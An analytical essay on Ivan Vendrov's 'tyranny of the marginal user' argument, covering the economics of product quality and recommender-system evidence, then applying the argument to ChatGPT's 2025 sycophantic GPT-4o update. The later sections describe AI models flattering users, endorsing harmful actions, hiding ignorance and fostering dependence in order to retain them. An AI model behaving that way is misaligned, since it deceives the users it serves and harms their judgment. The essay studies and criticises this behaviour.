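# The Tyranny of the Marginal User: Ivan Vendrov's Argument and Its Application to AI Products

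## What Vendrov argued, and the economics behind it

In his 2023 essay *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, Ivan Vendrov, a software engineer and AI researcher, proposed an explanation for why popular consumer software seems to get worse over the years even though companies keep spending on it. A marginal user is someone nearly indifferent between using a product and not using it, so a small design change can win or lose them. Vendrov argued that companies design for marginal users at the expense of committed users, who get enough from a product to stay even if it gets somewhat worse. Economists call committed users "inframarginal" and have known since the 1970s that a firm with market power may have too little reason to care what these users think of its product.

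Vendrov was a former Google software engineer when he wrote the essay. According to *Ivan Vendrov*, a career profile on The Org, he contributed to Research and Search projects at Google, co-founded a company called Omni, and held jobs at the AI company Anthropic and the image-generation company Midjourney. He had also co-written research on recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees in a feed. His essay includes no internal data from Google and is based on what he saw there and what he noticed as a customer.

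As a customer, Vendrov noticed the decline of OkCupid, a dating site that opened in 2004 and matched its members by their answers to multiple-choice questions. He remembered a site that rewarded reading and searching, but by 2023 he found it was nearly a copy of Tinder, where users look at a face and swipe. He made the same complaint about endless feeds and about Google Search, which he thought had become useless for complicated queries. He named Reddit and Craigslist as sites that stayed useful because their software had hardly changed. Match Group owns both OkCupid and Tinder, which may also explain why they are similar.

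### From flat revenue to missing features

The argument starts from how consumer software earns money. Most apps charge every user the same flat fee, and often the fee is zero and advertisers pay instead. A person who would be lost without the app therefore brings in roughly as much as one who barely cares about it. Network effects make the indifferent person even more valuable to the company. A product has network effects when its value to each user depends on how many others use it, or on who they are. For example, people want the word processor their colleagues have so they can swap files. So a company gains even from users who get almost nothing out of its app, because they add to the audience for advertisements and make it harder for a rival to lure everyone else away.

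Managers turn this interest into a target, usually daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use a product on a given day. Someone who opens an app for ten seconds counts the same as someone who runs a business on it. As a result, Vendrov argued, a company with a billion users cares mainly about the next one. He conceded that committed users do leave if a company neglects them for long enough. But they leave slowly, and by then the people who made the decisions have been promoted.

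The last step is the A/B test, an experiment that gives a random share of users a changed version of a product and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. If DAU rises in the test group, the company releases the change to everyone. In 2014 OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder publicly described three experiments the site had run on its members, and ITPro's *OKCupid admits to experiments on users* quotes his defence: "That's how websites work." Experiments need not do harm, and a dating site could test which version produces more lasting couples. The problem Vendrov describes comes from judging the result by DAU, which doesn't fall when a committed user loses a favourite feature and complains but still opens the app the next day.

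Vendrov's argument combines two complaints. In the first, a company understands its own interests well and its users still lose. In the second, a team pursues a short-run metric and harms the company too. Neither requires anyone to set out to exploit captive users, which separates Vendrov's account from "enshittification", Cory Doctorow's name for the decline of platforms that first lock users in and then take value from them.

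### A worked example

Suppose an app has 100 users, and each gets a surplus of $20 from it, meaning that the app is worth $20 more to them than their next best option. The company removes an advanced feature, which reduces each user's surplus by $8. They all stay, because the app is still worth $12 more to them than the alternative. The simpler app attracts 5 new users with a surplus of $1 each. If every user brings in $3, the company gains $15, and an A/B test on daily active users would show a clear success. But total user surplus falls by $795, because the existing users lose $800 and the new ones gain $5.

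The company gains only if fewer than 5 of the old users leave; at 5 it breaks even. How many leave depends on how the surplus is spread, which the average doesn't show. If the average stays at 20 but individual surpluses run evenly from 0 to 40, a fifth of the old users have a surplus below 8. Those 20 people leave and 5 arrive, which makes the company $45 worse off, so it would keep the feature. Vendrov's argument therefore needs committed users whose surplus is well above the point at which they would leave, or who take so long to leave that the test ends first. If those 20 leave gradually over a year and the test lasts two weeks, the result can still be positive.

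The losses to users also add up when the company repeats such changes. In the original example, it can remove a second feature worth 8 and still keep all 100 users, each now with a surplus of 4. If it removes a third such feature, they all leave. The company could not have predicted this from the first two tests, because DAU does not measure how much surplus users have left.

Network effects would roughly offset the old users' loss if each newcomer made the app more valuable to each old user by about 1.6. That might happen on a messaging service, but it is hard to see why it would with a photo editor. If the company could charge separately for the advanced feature, it could collect up to $800 for something it removed to earn $15. This is the appeal of price tiers, where a company sells different versions of a product at different prices.

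### Marl

Vendrov caricatures the marginal user as a character named Marl. If an app has not caught Marl's interest within a second or so, he swipes away to TikTok. He has one working thumb, which he uses to scroll, and he will never open a menu or change a setting. He also spends hours every night reading political articles that make him angry, and a conscientious designer might wonder whether he really wants to.

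So the designer adds a small "see less like this" button under each item. The button takes up space that could have held a headline or a picture of a puppy. Marl is bored for an instant and leaves for good. DAU falls in the A/B test, the designer mentions user agency to the launch committee, and the company drops the button. The benefit to people who would have used it to improve their feeds doesn't show up in DAU, because they were going to come back the next day anyway.

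Vendrov added that Marl can also be a state of mind, one that nearly everybody enters while scrolling half-asleep in bed or waiting in an airport queue. This makes the caricature less insulting. It also changes the argument, because DAU counts people by the day, and a person who would never delete an app can still be undecided about opening it on a tired evening. On this reading, the company neglects the same people it pursues, because it serves them when they are most distracted and ignores what they want when they are paying attention.

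Marl is about to leave, gets little value from the app, and has no patience, yet he scrolls for hours. Only the first property makes him marginal, and the others don't follow from it. A professional illustrator choosing between two excellent drawing programs is also marginal, because the second program is nearly as good as the first, and a company that wanted to win her would add advanced features. Someone who scrolls for six hours every night seems unlikely to leave. He may regret the time, but he will be back tomorrow, and a company that counts only daily active users has no special reason to keep him for the sixth hour.

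A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on its product, because it can show them more advertisements. That gives it a motive to maximise engagement, the measured use of a product, such as time spent or clicks, whether or not the use benefits anyone. This motive differs from wanting to win over undecided users, and it can lead the company to focus on different people. Vendrov's premise that each user brings in the same revenue fits subscriptions best. When advertisers pay, heavy users are worth more than light ones, so the company has reason to care about how much time they spend, though it may still be indifferent to how much good the app does them.

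### Spence's monopolist

The older economics concerns firms that charge a price. In *Monopoly, Quality and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence considered a monopolist that sets both a product's price and some aspect of its quality. He argued that the market fails because prices don't convey how much inframarginal consumers value quality. To correct the monopolist, a regulator would need to know the average valuation across all consumers in the market, which Spence thought was difficult to find out.

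Ellison gives a compact version in *Monopoly*, lecture slides for a 2022 course at MIT. Each consumer buys one unit or none. Consumers differ by a type, θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a consumer of type θ values a unit of quality *s* at *v(s; θ)*, which rises with both. A firm that sells to a share *q* of consumers sells to those who value the product most, and it can charge only what the last buyer, the one among them who values it least, will pay, *v(s; 1 − q)*. The firm raises quality until a further improvement would add as much to the cost of a unit as to its value to the last buyer. A planner maximizing total benefit would raise quality until the added cost equalled the average added value across everyone served. Suppose an improvement costs $2 a unit and is worth $10 to the typical buyer but $1 to the last one. The firm can raise its price by only $1 without losing the last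 buyer, so it will not make the improvement.

The result depends a good deal on the assumptions that one seller offers one version at one price and that buyers know what they are getting. If all buyers are alike, the marginal buyer is the average buyer and the distortion vanishes. Ellison also points to a second effect that often works the other way. A monopolist sells to too few people, and those few are the keen ones, so it may choose quite high quality for them.

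Suppose a unit of quality *s* is worth θ*s* to a consumer of type θ and costs *s*²/2 to make. The monopolist then serves a third of consumers at quality 2/3. The ideal quality for those buyers would be 5/6, so they get less than they should. But a planner who could also choose how many people to serve would serve two thirds of consumers, twice as many as the monopolist, and would choose the same quality of 2/3 because this larger group values quality less on average.

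A free app loses this offset because the company has no price to keep high, and so no reason to turn anyone away. It also neglects committed users more completely than Spence's monopolist does, which supports Vendrov's argument. After an improvement, the monopolist can charge every buyer more, by the amount the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer. A company with a price of zero earns from an improvement only through the people it brings in or keeps, or through the extra time they spend.

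Under Spence's result, however, a monopolist's quality can be too high as well as too low. *Economic Incentives in Software Design* (Varian, 1993) gives a short derivation that shows why. Because the monopolist has already maximised profit, a slight change in quality leaves profit unchanged. Any effect on welfare must therefore come through consumer surplus, which equals the number of buyers times the gap between average and marginal willingness to pay. An improvement that everyone values equally shifts the demand curve up and leaves the gap unchanged. If keen buyers value the improvement more, the curve tilts and the gap widens, and the monopolist supplies too little of it. If reluctant buyers value it more, the gap narrows and the monopolist supplies too much.

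Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, argues that the tilt is hard to use in practice because an analyst needs to know it along the whole demand curve, and nobody observes the inframarginal part. He also notes that some benefits do not depend on how much a person consumes. For example, a household may value high water pressure in case of fire without using any more water because of it. Under a range of plausible cost conditions, a monopolist supplies less pressure than is efficient. Similarly, a software user may value being able to export all their data without ever doing so, and an A/B test that measures use would show no value in that feature.

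### Software that is too easy to learn

Varian, who later became Google's chief economist, applied Spence's idea to software three decades before Vendrov's essay. He separated ease of learning from ease of operation, which reviewers group together as ease of use. Learning a program takes effort once, whereas operating it takes effort with every use. Menus and help screens make a program easy to learn, and keyboard commands make it quick to operate. A designer can improve both, but working on one leaves less time for the other.

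In Varian's main model, a person uses a program *n* times, gains *b* and bears an operating cost *v* each time, and pays a learning cost *F* and a price *p*. Their surplus is (*b* − *v*)*n* − *F* − *p*. The marginal buyer has zero surplus and is always the lightest user among the buyers. Lower learning costs help every buyer by the same amount, so the monopolist has the right incentive to reduce them. Lower operating costs help heavy users most, but they would buy the program anyway, so the monopolist invests too little in speed and power. He gives the example of a command for transposing two words, which a daily writer would appreciate and an occasional one would never discover. He makes the same argument about customer support, saying that companies spend on hand-holding because "it's the new users who bring in the new dollars".

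This model yields software that is too clumsy for experts. To get software that is too simple, Varian changes the assumptions. Everyone now uses the program equally often, as with tax software once a year, and people differ only in how hard they find it to learn. The marginal buyer is then the slowest learner among the buyers and gains more than the average buyer from each simplification. The monopolist therefore spends too much on making the program easy, and, with the number of buyers held constant, welfare would rise if the program were harder to learn. Varian presents this as an extreme case. His marginal buyer is the closest match in the older literature to Marl, Vendrov's user with one working thumb.

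Three of Varian's assumptions affect how widely his result applies: the seller has market power, sells a single version, and cannot charge by use. He thought market power was realistic for software because nearly all the costs come before the first copy and network effects favour the largest firm. He shows that a seller who could monitor use and charge for it would have no reason to distort the design, because they could turn the heavy user's benefit into revenue. He also mentions upgrades as a way to earn money from committed users, but doubts that they solve the problem, since companies typically sell each new release to newcomers as well.

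Like Varian's charge by use, advertising makes revenue rise with use. But his remedy works because the charge follows the benefit a person gets from each use, and the price of an advertisement does not follow that benefit. A company can therefore earn the same amount from an hour of useful work as from an hour of angry scrolling.

### Who stands at the margin of a network

Spence leaves out the network effects that Vendrov relies on, as does Varian's formal model. *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) includes them. It models platforms that serve two groups, such as readers and advertisers, where the size of one group affects the quality of what the other gets. A profit-seeking platform considers only how these effects bear on marginal users. If a newspaper's loyal readers dislike advertising more than its marginal readers do, for example, it prints too many advertisements,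 because the loyal readers will keep buying it anyway. Weyl expects credit card companies to make too little effort to sign up shops, because loyal cardholders care more than marginal ones about how many shops accept the card. He offers both examples as illustrations of what the theory allows, not as findings about either industry, and cites work suggesting that readers may not dislike advertisements.

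His model also formalizes the difficulty with Marl. Users differ both in what they get from the platform itself and in what they get from the other people on it. At any given price, marginal users can include some who gain a great deal from the network but find the service burdensome to join, and others who gain little but find it easy to join. A company that knows only that a user is marginal therefore knows very little about what would please them.

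Veiga and Weyl (2011), in *Multidimensional Heterogeneity and Platform Design*, add that marginal users differ in how much they contribute. Each design change attracts some undecided users and repels others, and the platform wants the change that attracts those who contribute most. In their example, American radio stations introduced soap operas to attract women, who were valuable to advertisers because they controlled household spending. This qualifies the claim that even low-value users are worth having. Users who get little from a product are worth having as long as they are valuable to advertisers or other users, but some may have negative value. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models that possibility by assuming, without measuring it, that people who care more about a network's size than its quality also post worse material. If that is true, a platform that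 grows by recruiting such people lowers the average quality of what its committed users came to read, even if it never removes a feature.

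## Rival explanations and the evidence from recommender systems

In Cory Doctorow's account of software decline, as in Vendrov's, the people who lose are those who will stay anyway. His 2024 column *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* describes platforms that treat users well until leaving becomes difficult, then make the service worse for them to please paying business customers. Once those customers can't easily leave either, the company makes the service worse for them too, leaving both groups just enough value to stay. Companies can do this because software lets them change prices, rankings and pay from moment to moment and person by person, which Doctorow calls "twiddling". He argues that this happened because four restraints on managers weakened, not because managers became greedier. The restraints were competitors, regulators, users' own defences such as ad blockers, and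 employees who could refuse to make a product worse because they could easily find another job.

In Doctorow's account, the gains go to advertisers and sellers, and then to shareholders, so the product should fill up with ads and fees. In Vendrov's, they go to people who were barely interested in the product, so it should lose features. Vendrov's argument alone doesn't easily explain a rise in advertising, because undecided users are the first to leave when ads multiply, and a company that cared only about DAU would show fewer ads. But a dating site that replaces long profiles with swiping earns nothing directly from the change, so it is a poor example of the extraction Doctorow describes.

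The economist Paul Krugman thinks the pattern extends well beyond social platforms. In *The General Theory of Enshittification*, he models a firm whose product becomes more attractive as more people use it. The firm's most profitable plan is to offer very good value until the network is large and then exploit its customers. The model leaves out quality, so the firm exploits them by suddenly raising the price. The customer base then stops growing but doesn't collapse, which Krugman thinks describes Facebook better than Doctorow's original prediction that platforms die. A free service has no price to raise, but Meyvis points out in *Is software enshittified?* that it can degrade the experience, for example by showing more advertisements.

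Krugman's firm attracts newcomers by being generous, and existing customers benefit too until growth ends. In Vendrov's argument, attracting newcomers makes the product worse, so the decline can begin while the user base is still growing. The difference narrows as a market fills up. The chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, who blogs as apenwarr (2025), argues in *The evasive evitability of enshittification* that companies ruin good products out of fear, either because they have reached nearly everyone they ever will or because the founders have lost control to people who don't understand why the product grew. Once a company has reached nearly everyone it will, the remaining non-users mostly don't much want the product, and a company that insists on further growth has to design for someone like Marl.

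Belleflamme, in *“Enshittification”, Explained*, objects that a platform can't take all the value, because its users create much of it for one another. If they feel exploited and leave, there is less to take. Vendrov's argument has a similar limit, since the company in the 100-user example can remove two features but not a third. Still, the threat of departures protects only users who are close to leaving, which committed users are not. Belleflamme adds that fierce competition can also ruin a service. In China's food-delivery wars, Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on subsidies and discounts that delighted customers at first, while merchants' margins and riders' pay suffered.

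Vendrov is closer to Belleflamme than to Doctorow on competition. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov wrote that companies with recommender systems don't behave like monopolies, because they sell ways to occupy time and the market for people's time is extremely competitive. He thought a monopoly might even be better, since it wouldn't have to compete for attention. Doctorow would expect more competition to improve products, but under Vendrov's argument it could make them worse, because with more rivals, more users are likely to leave when they get bored.

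### Whether anything has declined

In 2026 the venture capital firm a16z published an article by Ruby Thelot, a professor of design and media theory at New York University, who denies that platforms have got worse. According to 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real*, Thelot thinks the complaints come from ageing Western users who expect platforms to keep catering to them, while younger people and people in other countries benefit a lot from the same products. He points to rising use and to the American Customer Satisfaction Index, whose 2026 entertainment study of 30,886 customers found that satisfaction with social media had risen 1 percent, to 75 out of 100.

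Total use is a poor test of Vendrov's argument, because both a rise and a decline would fit it. He predicts rising use, and the app in the 100-user example ends up with 105 users and $795 less surplus. Whether use is rising is also disputed. A month after Thelot's article, Elizabeth Nolan Brown wrote in Reason's *The millennial internet is dead, and politicians killed it* (2026) that social media use is declining and that passive scrolling has replaced conversation. In Reason's *The end of social media* (2026), she argued that algorithms and short videos drove engagement but also made it easier to quit. A decline would weaken Thelot's case but fit Vendrov's argument, because users leave once a company has used up their surplus.

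Satisfaction is a better measure, because an annoyed user who stays can still give a low score. But the index covers things like loading speed, ease of navigation and the freshness of content. Someone could rate all of these highly and still regret the time they spent, and 404 Media cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 52 percent of Americans said they spent too much time on social media. Downes (2026), in *“Enshittification” Isn’t Real*, notes that the index's publisher warns of record complaints, though that warning is about American customers in general, not social media. The score is also an average over that year's social media users, so it can rise while earlier users grow unhappier or leave.

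Thelot and Vendrov both think companies reshaped their products for people other than their early users, but they reach opposite verdicts because Thelot believes the new users gain a lot and Vendrov believes they gain little. In the 100-user example, the five newcomers would have to gain more than $160 each to make up for the old users' loss of $800. If the simpler app attracted 100 newcomers, a little over $8 each would be enough. For a platform that has added billions of people since its early days, Thelot could well be right about total benefit even if every early user is worse off. Settling the question would require an estimate of how much value each group gets from the product, which neither usage nor a loading-speed score provides.

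### OkCupid and the unused button

OkCupid's owner may simply have copied Tinder, which had already shown that many people would swipe. Vendrov himself doubts that similarity makes for good relationships. His evidence that the old site worked is mainly that he enjoyed the dates, and one user's experience isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A broader objection is that simple design serves most people well, including committed users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. It summarizes a workshop of 18 people from universities and large content platforms. Most of the platforms reported that only a few percent of users ever use a ranking control other than the follow button. If so few people would have pressed Marl's "see less like this" button, leaving it out might have been good design.

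But low use of a setting is weak evidence of low demand for it. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021 about a setting that hides "like" counts. When users had to turn it on themselves, 0.72 percent did, but 35 percent left it on when it was the default. Most people in the second group evidently wanted the counts back, but the share who were content without them was far larger than one would guess from the opt-in rate.

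On the forum, Vendrov gave a similar reason why Facebook has no switch for turning off inflammatory political news. He reckoned that 99 percent of users never use such switches, so adding one wouldn't change any metric and no engineer has an incentive to build it. He thought some users are lazy, but most don't trust a switch with a short label to filter out the right things. This mechanism is simpler than the one in his essay, where the button drives Marl away, because it doesn't depend on any user leaving.

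A control can also help people who never use it. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike, and added those predictions to its ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

### What engagement ranking selects

Four years before the essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that companies tune recommender systems for clicks, time spent and daily active users, which are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They wanted systems that aim for what a person would choose with more information and more time to think. For example, a site could show users once a month how they had divided their time between politics, sports and education, and let them set the division they would prefer. They also blamed recommender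 systems for addiction and political radicalization, but a 2021 update to the post concedes that the evidence for such harms is weak.

Vendrov and Nixon thought such systems were lacking because the research was difficult and no single company had enough reason to fund it. They expected companies to adopt better recommenders once these were shown to be practical and profitable. On the forum, Vendrov went further and said that most companies would optimize for a well-validated measure of value to users even if it slowed short-term growth somewhat. There was some precedent for this, as *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) described cases in which companies had modified real recommender systems to serve human values. The 2023 essay is more pessimistic, because a company that profits from pursuing marginal users has no reason to adopt the better measure.

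Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. The algorithm's picks expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological tweets, and 0.24 more hostility towards political opponents. Among political tweets, participants preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06.

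Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, at least, use and stated preference diverge. Whether marginal users are the reason is less clear. Milli and colleagues recruited only people who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. If Twitter were sacrificing regular users to please marginal ones, we might expect these regulars to dislike its choices overall, but they didn't. However, a chronological list is easy to improve on, so a feed could be better than one and still be much worse for regulars than it could be.

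The researchers also re-ranked each reader's roughly twenty tweets by that reader's own ratings, a small version of what Vendrov and Nixon had proposed. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest a cause that has little to do with indifferent users. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm favoured when choosing among those accounts' posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15), although in a replication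 this mismatch appeared only for Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like". They haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If they are right, the most argumentative users shape the feed, and Marl, who only scrolls, has little influence on it.

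### Whether longer tests would help

Ranking by predicted engagement makes people return more often. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over the next three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that on several platforms, users given such feeds also returned less often, and that the gap lasted for months or years. But they found that companies can often raise long-term retention further by ranking partly on quality, even if engagement drops at first.

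Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The biggest effect came from removing the terms that penalized clickbait and "ad farms", which are pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the users in this group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube made the opposite change and demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Anyone who judged either change by its first few weeks would have been wrong about its long-term effect.

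These results suggest a different diagnosis from Vendrov's. If better quality raises retention in the long run, even a company that cares only about DAU should want it, provided the company looks two years ahead. The problem would then be short tests and short-sighted metrics, which the company could fix without caring more about committed users. But if committed users stay even when quality falls, within limits, no retention test, however long, will show that the product has become worse for them. The company would need a different goal or a way to charge for what those users value.

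Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and long run. Researchers at Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95 percent of them, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results. These findings make it unlikely that short tests explain most bad product decisions. But two months may be too short to tell, since Facebook's result reversed at some point between one month and two years. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

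The experts also named changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests as main exceptions. Facebook found another when it began sending only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results, and they searched more to finish the same task but gradually came back less often. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on DAU.

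Short tests also include too many highly active users and can miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. They are therefore bad at detecting people who might join or return next month, who are marginal users in the most literal sense. They do detect regular users deciding whether to open the app on an evening when they're tired, who fit Vendrov's description of Marl as a state of mind better than his description of Marl as a person.

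Most of the quality changes in these experiments removed things that annoy nearly everybody, such as clickbait and irrelevant notifications. Retention rose, which suggests that marginal users also dislike these things once they have seen enough of them. This is little evidence about features that only committed users value, such as OkCupid's hundreds of questions or good results for complicated searches. A company might remove one of those features and see no effect on retention after two weeks or even two years.

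A survey could detect the loss in principle, but Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes don't measurably affect overall satisfaction. Even Facebook's large 2018 change, which favoured posts that people were likely to discuss, raised the number of users reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5 percent. A company could remove ten features that its committed users value, testing each removal separately, and find no measurable harm in any test.

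## Does the argument explain flattering chatbots?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users got by default. The update did well in A/B tests but drew many complaints within days. The new version was so sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice, that OpenAI withdrew it. As in Vendrov's essay, a company trusted figures that looked good while its product got worse, but it is harder to establish that marginal users were the reason.

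### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

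Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users that tracked ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage. The evaluations looked good and the test users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt it was "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have supported them, and the company sided with the users. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday night OpenAI was rewriting the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

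OpenAI's accounts mention usage only in passing. It is much more prominent in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025 the product team was paying close attention to how many people came back each day or week. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that the winner, which staff called HH, was the version whose answers users preferred and that made them more likely to return daily. OpenAI released HH despite objections from the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, which said that the version pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

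The rise in daily returns is the best evidence that Vendrov's mechanism was at work. Only people who might otherwise have skipped a day can raise that figure. The employees' accounts don't show whether these people were newcomers about to leave or regular users in the half-attentive state that Vendrov also calls Marl.

OpenAI's response fits Vendrov's argument less well, because in that argument committed users complain and lose. OpenAI's most vocal users complained, and the company partly gave way within three days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went back to a late-March version called GG, which had gains in maths, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, although it was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described as too sycophantic.

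### What release tests select for

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, generalized from OpenAI's remark that the test users had liked the update. He argued that if a company releases only updates that pass an A/B test, and the test mainly tracks retention, the product will over time accumulate whatever retains users, even if nobody intended to build it. He compared this to evolution, with updates as mutations and the A/B test as natural selection. His post does not mention Vendrov or marginal users, but the mechanism is the last step of Vendrov's argument applied to chatbots.

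An update can raise retention by making the model more helpful, but Paleka pointed out that this is difficult and that there are easier ways. A model could agree with users and leave their misconceptions uncorrected. It could end each answer by suggesting another question, even when the user already has what they came for. It could avoid admitting ignorance, so that users don't try a rival, or encourage them to feel they have a relationship with it. It could also recommend a paid upgrade to a user who needs a feature that a competitor offers for free.

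These behaviours would work on different people. Hiding ignorance keeps someone who is about to try another chatbot, a clear example of a marginal user. A sense of relationship most strongly affects people who are already attached. Steering a customer away from a free alternative is closer to what Doctorow describes, since the company takes money from someone who trusts it.

Paleka conceded that the selection is weak. Deciding whether to release an update supplies about one bit of information, and he did not expect such tests to have played a major role in shaping models so far. He thought this might be changing, because OpenAI had bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, in September 2025. Choosing among several candidates, as OpenAI did in April, adds little, since picking the best of eight supplies three bits.

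Training on ratings is much more powerful than A/B testing because every rated answer can shift the model slightly. The thumbs signal probably did more than the A/B test to make HH flattering, and the test then favoured the result. When OpenAI's staff examined how they had made HH, they similarly found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### Who likes flattery

The best experiments suggest that many more people enjoy flattery than just those on the verge of leaving, so Vendrov's argument explains flattering chatbots less neatly than it would if only they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed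 the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 higher, apparently in percentage points. The models also took the poster's side in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had decided that the poster had. They endorsed 47 percent of 6,560 statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful actions.

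Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger with the imagined dilemmas, where participants who read an endorsing reply felt 43 to 62 percent more in the right and were 21 to 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship.

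Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted the model more. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions, both in the live conversations and in the one imagined-dilemma experiment for which the researchers give a percentage. They stated this intention after a single session, so it doesn't show that flattery keeps people coming back for months. People might tire of flattery, as they did of clickbait on Facebook. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism.

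A company can thus end up with a flattering chatbot in at least three ways, of which only selecting updates by retention is Vendrov's mechanism. Retention depends on people who are close to leaving or undecided about coming back that day. The company can also train on ratings, which are voluntary. People who rate often are presumably regular users, so ratings may give committed users more influence than marginal ones. Or the company can give ordinary users what they like, and Cheng's participants liked being told they were right.

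The difference matters because Spence's distortion arises only when marginal users want something different from the average user. If everyone enjoys flattery equally, a company that consulted only its most loyal customers would build the same sycophantic product. Cheng and colleagues measured traits such as gender, agreeableness and use of AI, and found that none of them significantly changed how much sycophancy raised participants' opinion of the model. This is only indirect evidence that marginal and average users respond to flattery alike, since someone can use AI a lot without being attached to any one chatbot, and the studies may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

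Flattery also harms people differently from the removal of a feature. A committed user who loses an advanced search option knows what is missing, but participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they would have been unlikely to complain about it in a survey. They lose out because what they enjoy in a conversation conflicts with what would serve them afterwards, and any user can face that conflict, marginal or not.

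### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people much less. In GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's testing, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores of 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. If flattery brings people back, a company that selected only for retention would have had little reason to make this change.

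Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the protest that the launch set off. OpenAI had removed the older models without warning. Some users had relied on them for work, and others felt they had lost a friend. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users.

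Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the protest. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it, for example at work. Many protesters, especially paying customers, were angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that one reason people wanted to keep GPT-4o was the value that had built up over long use.

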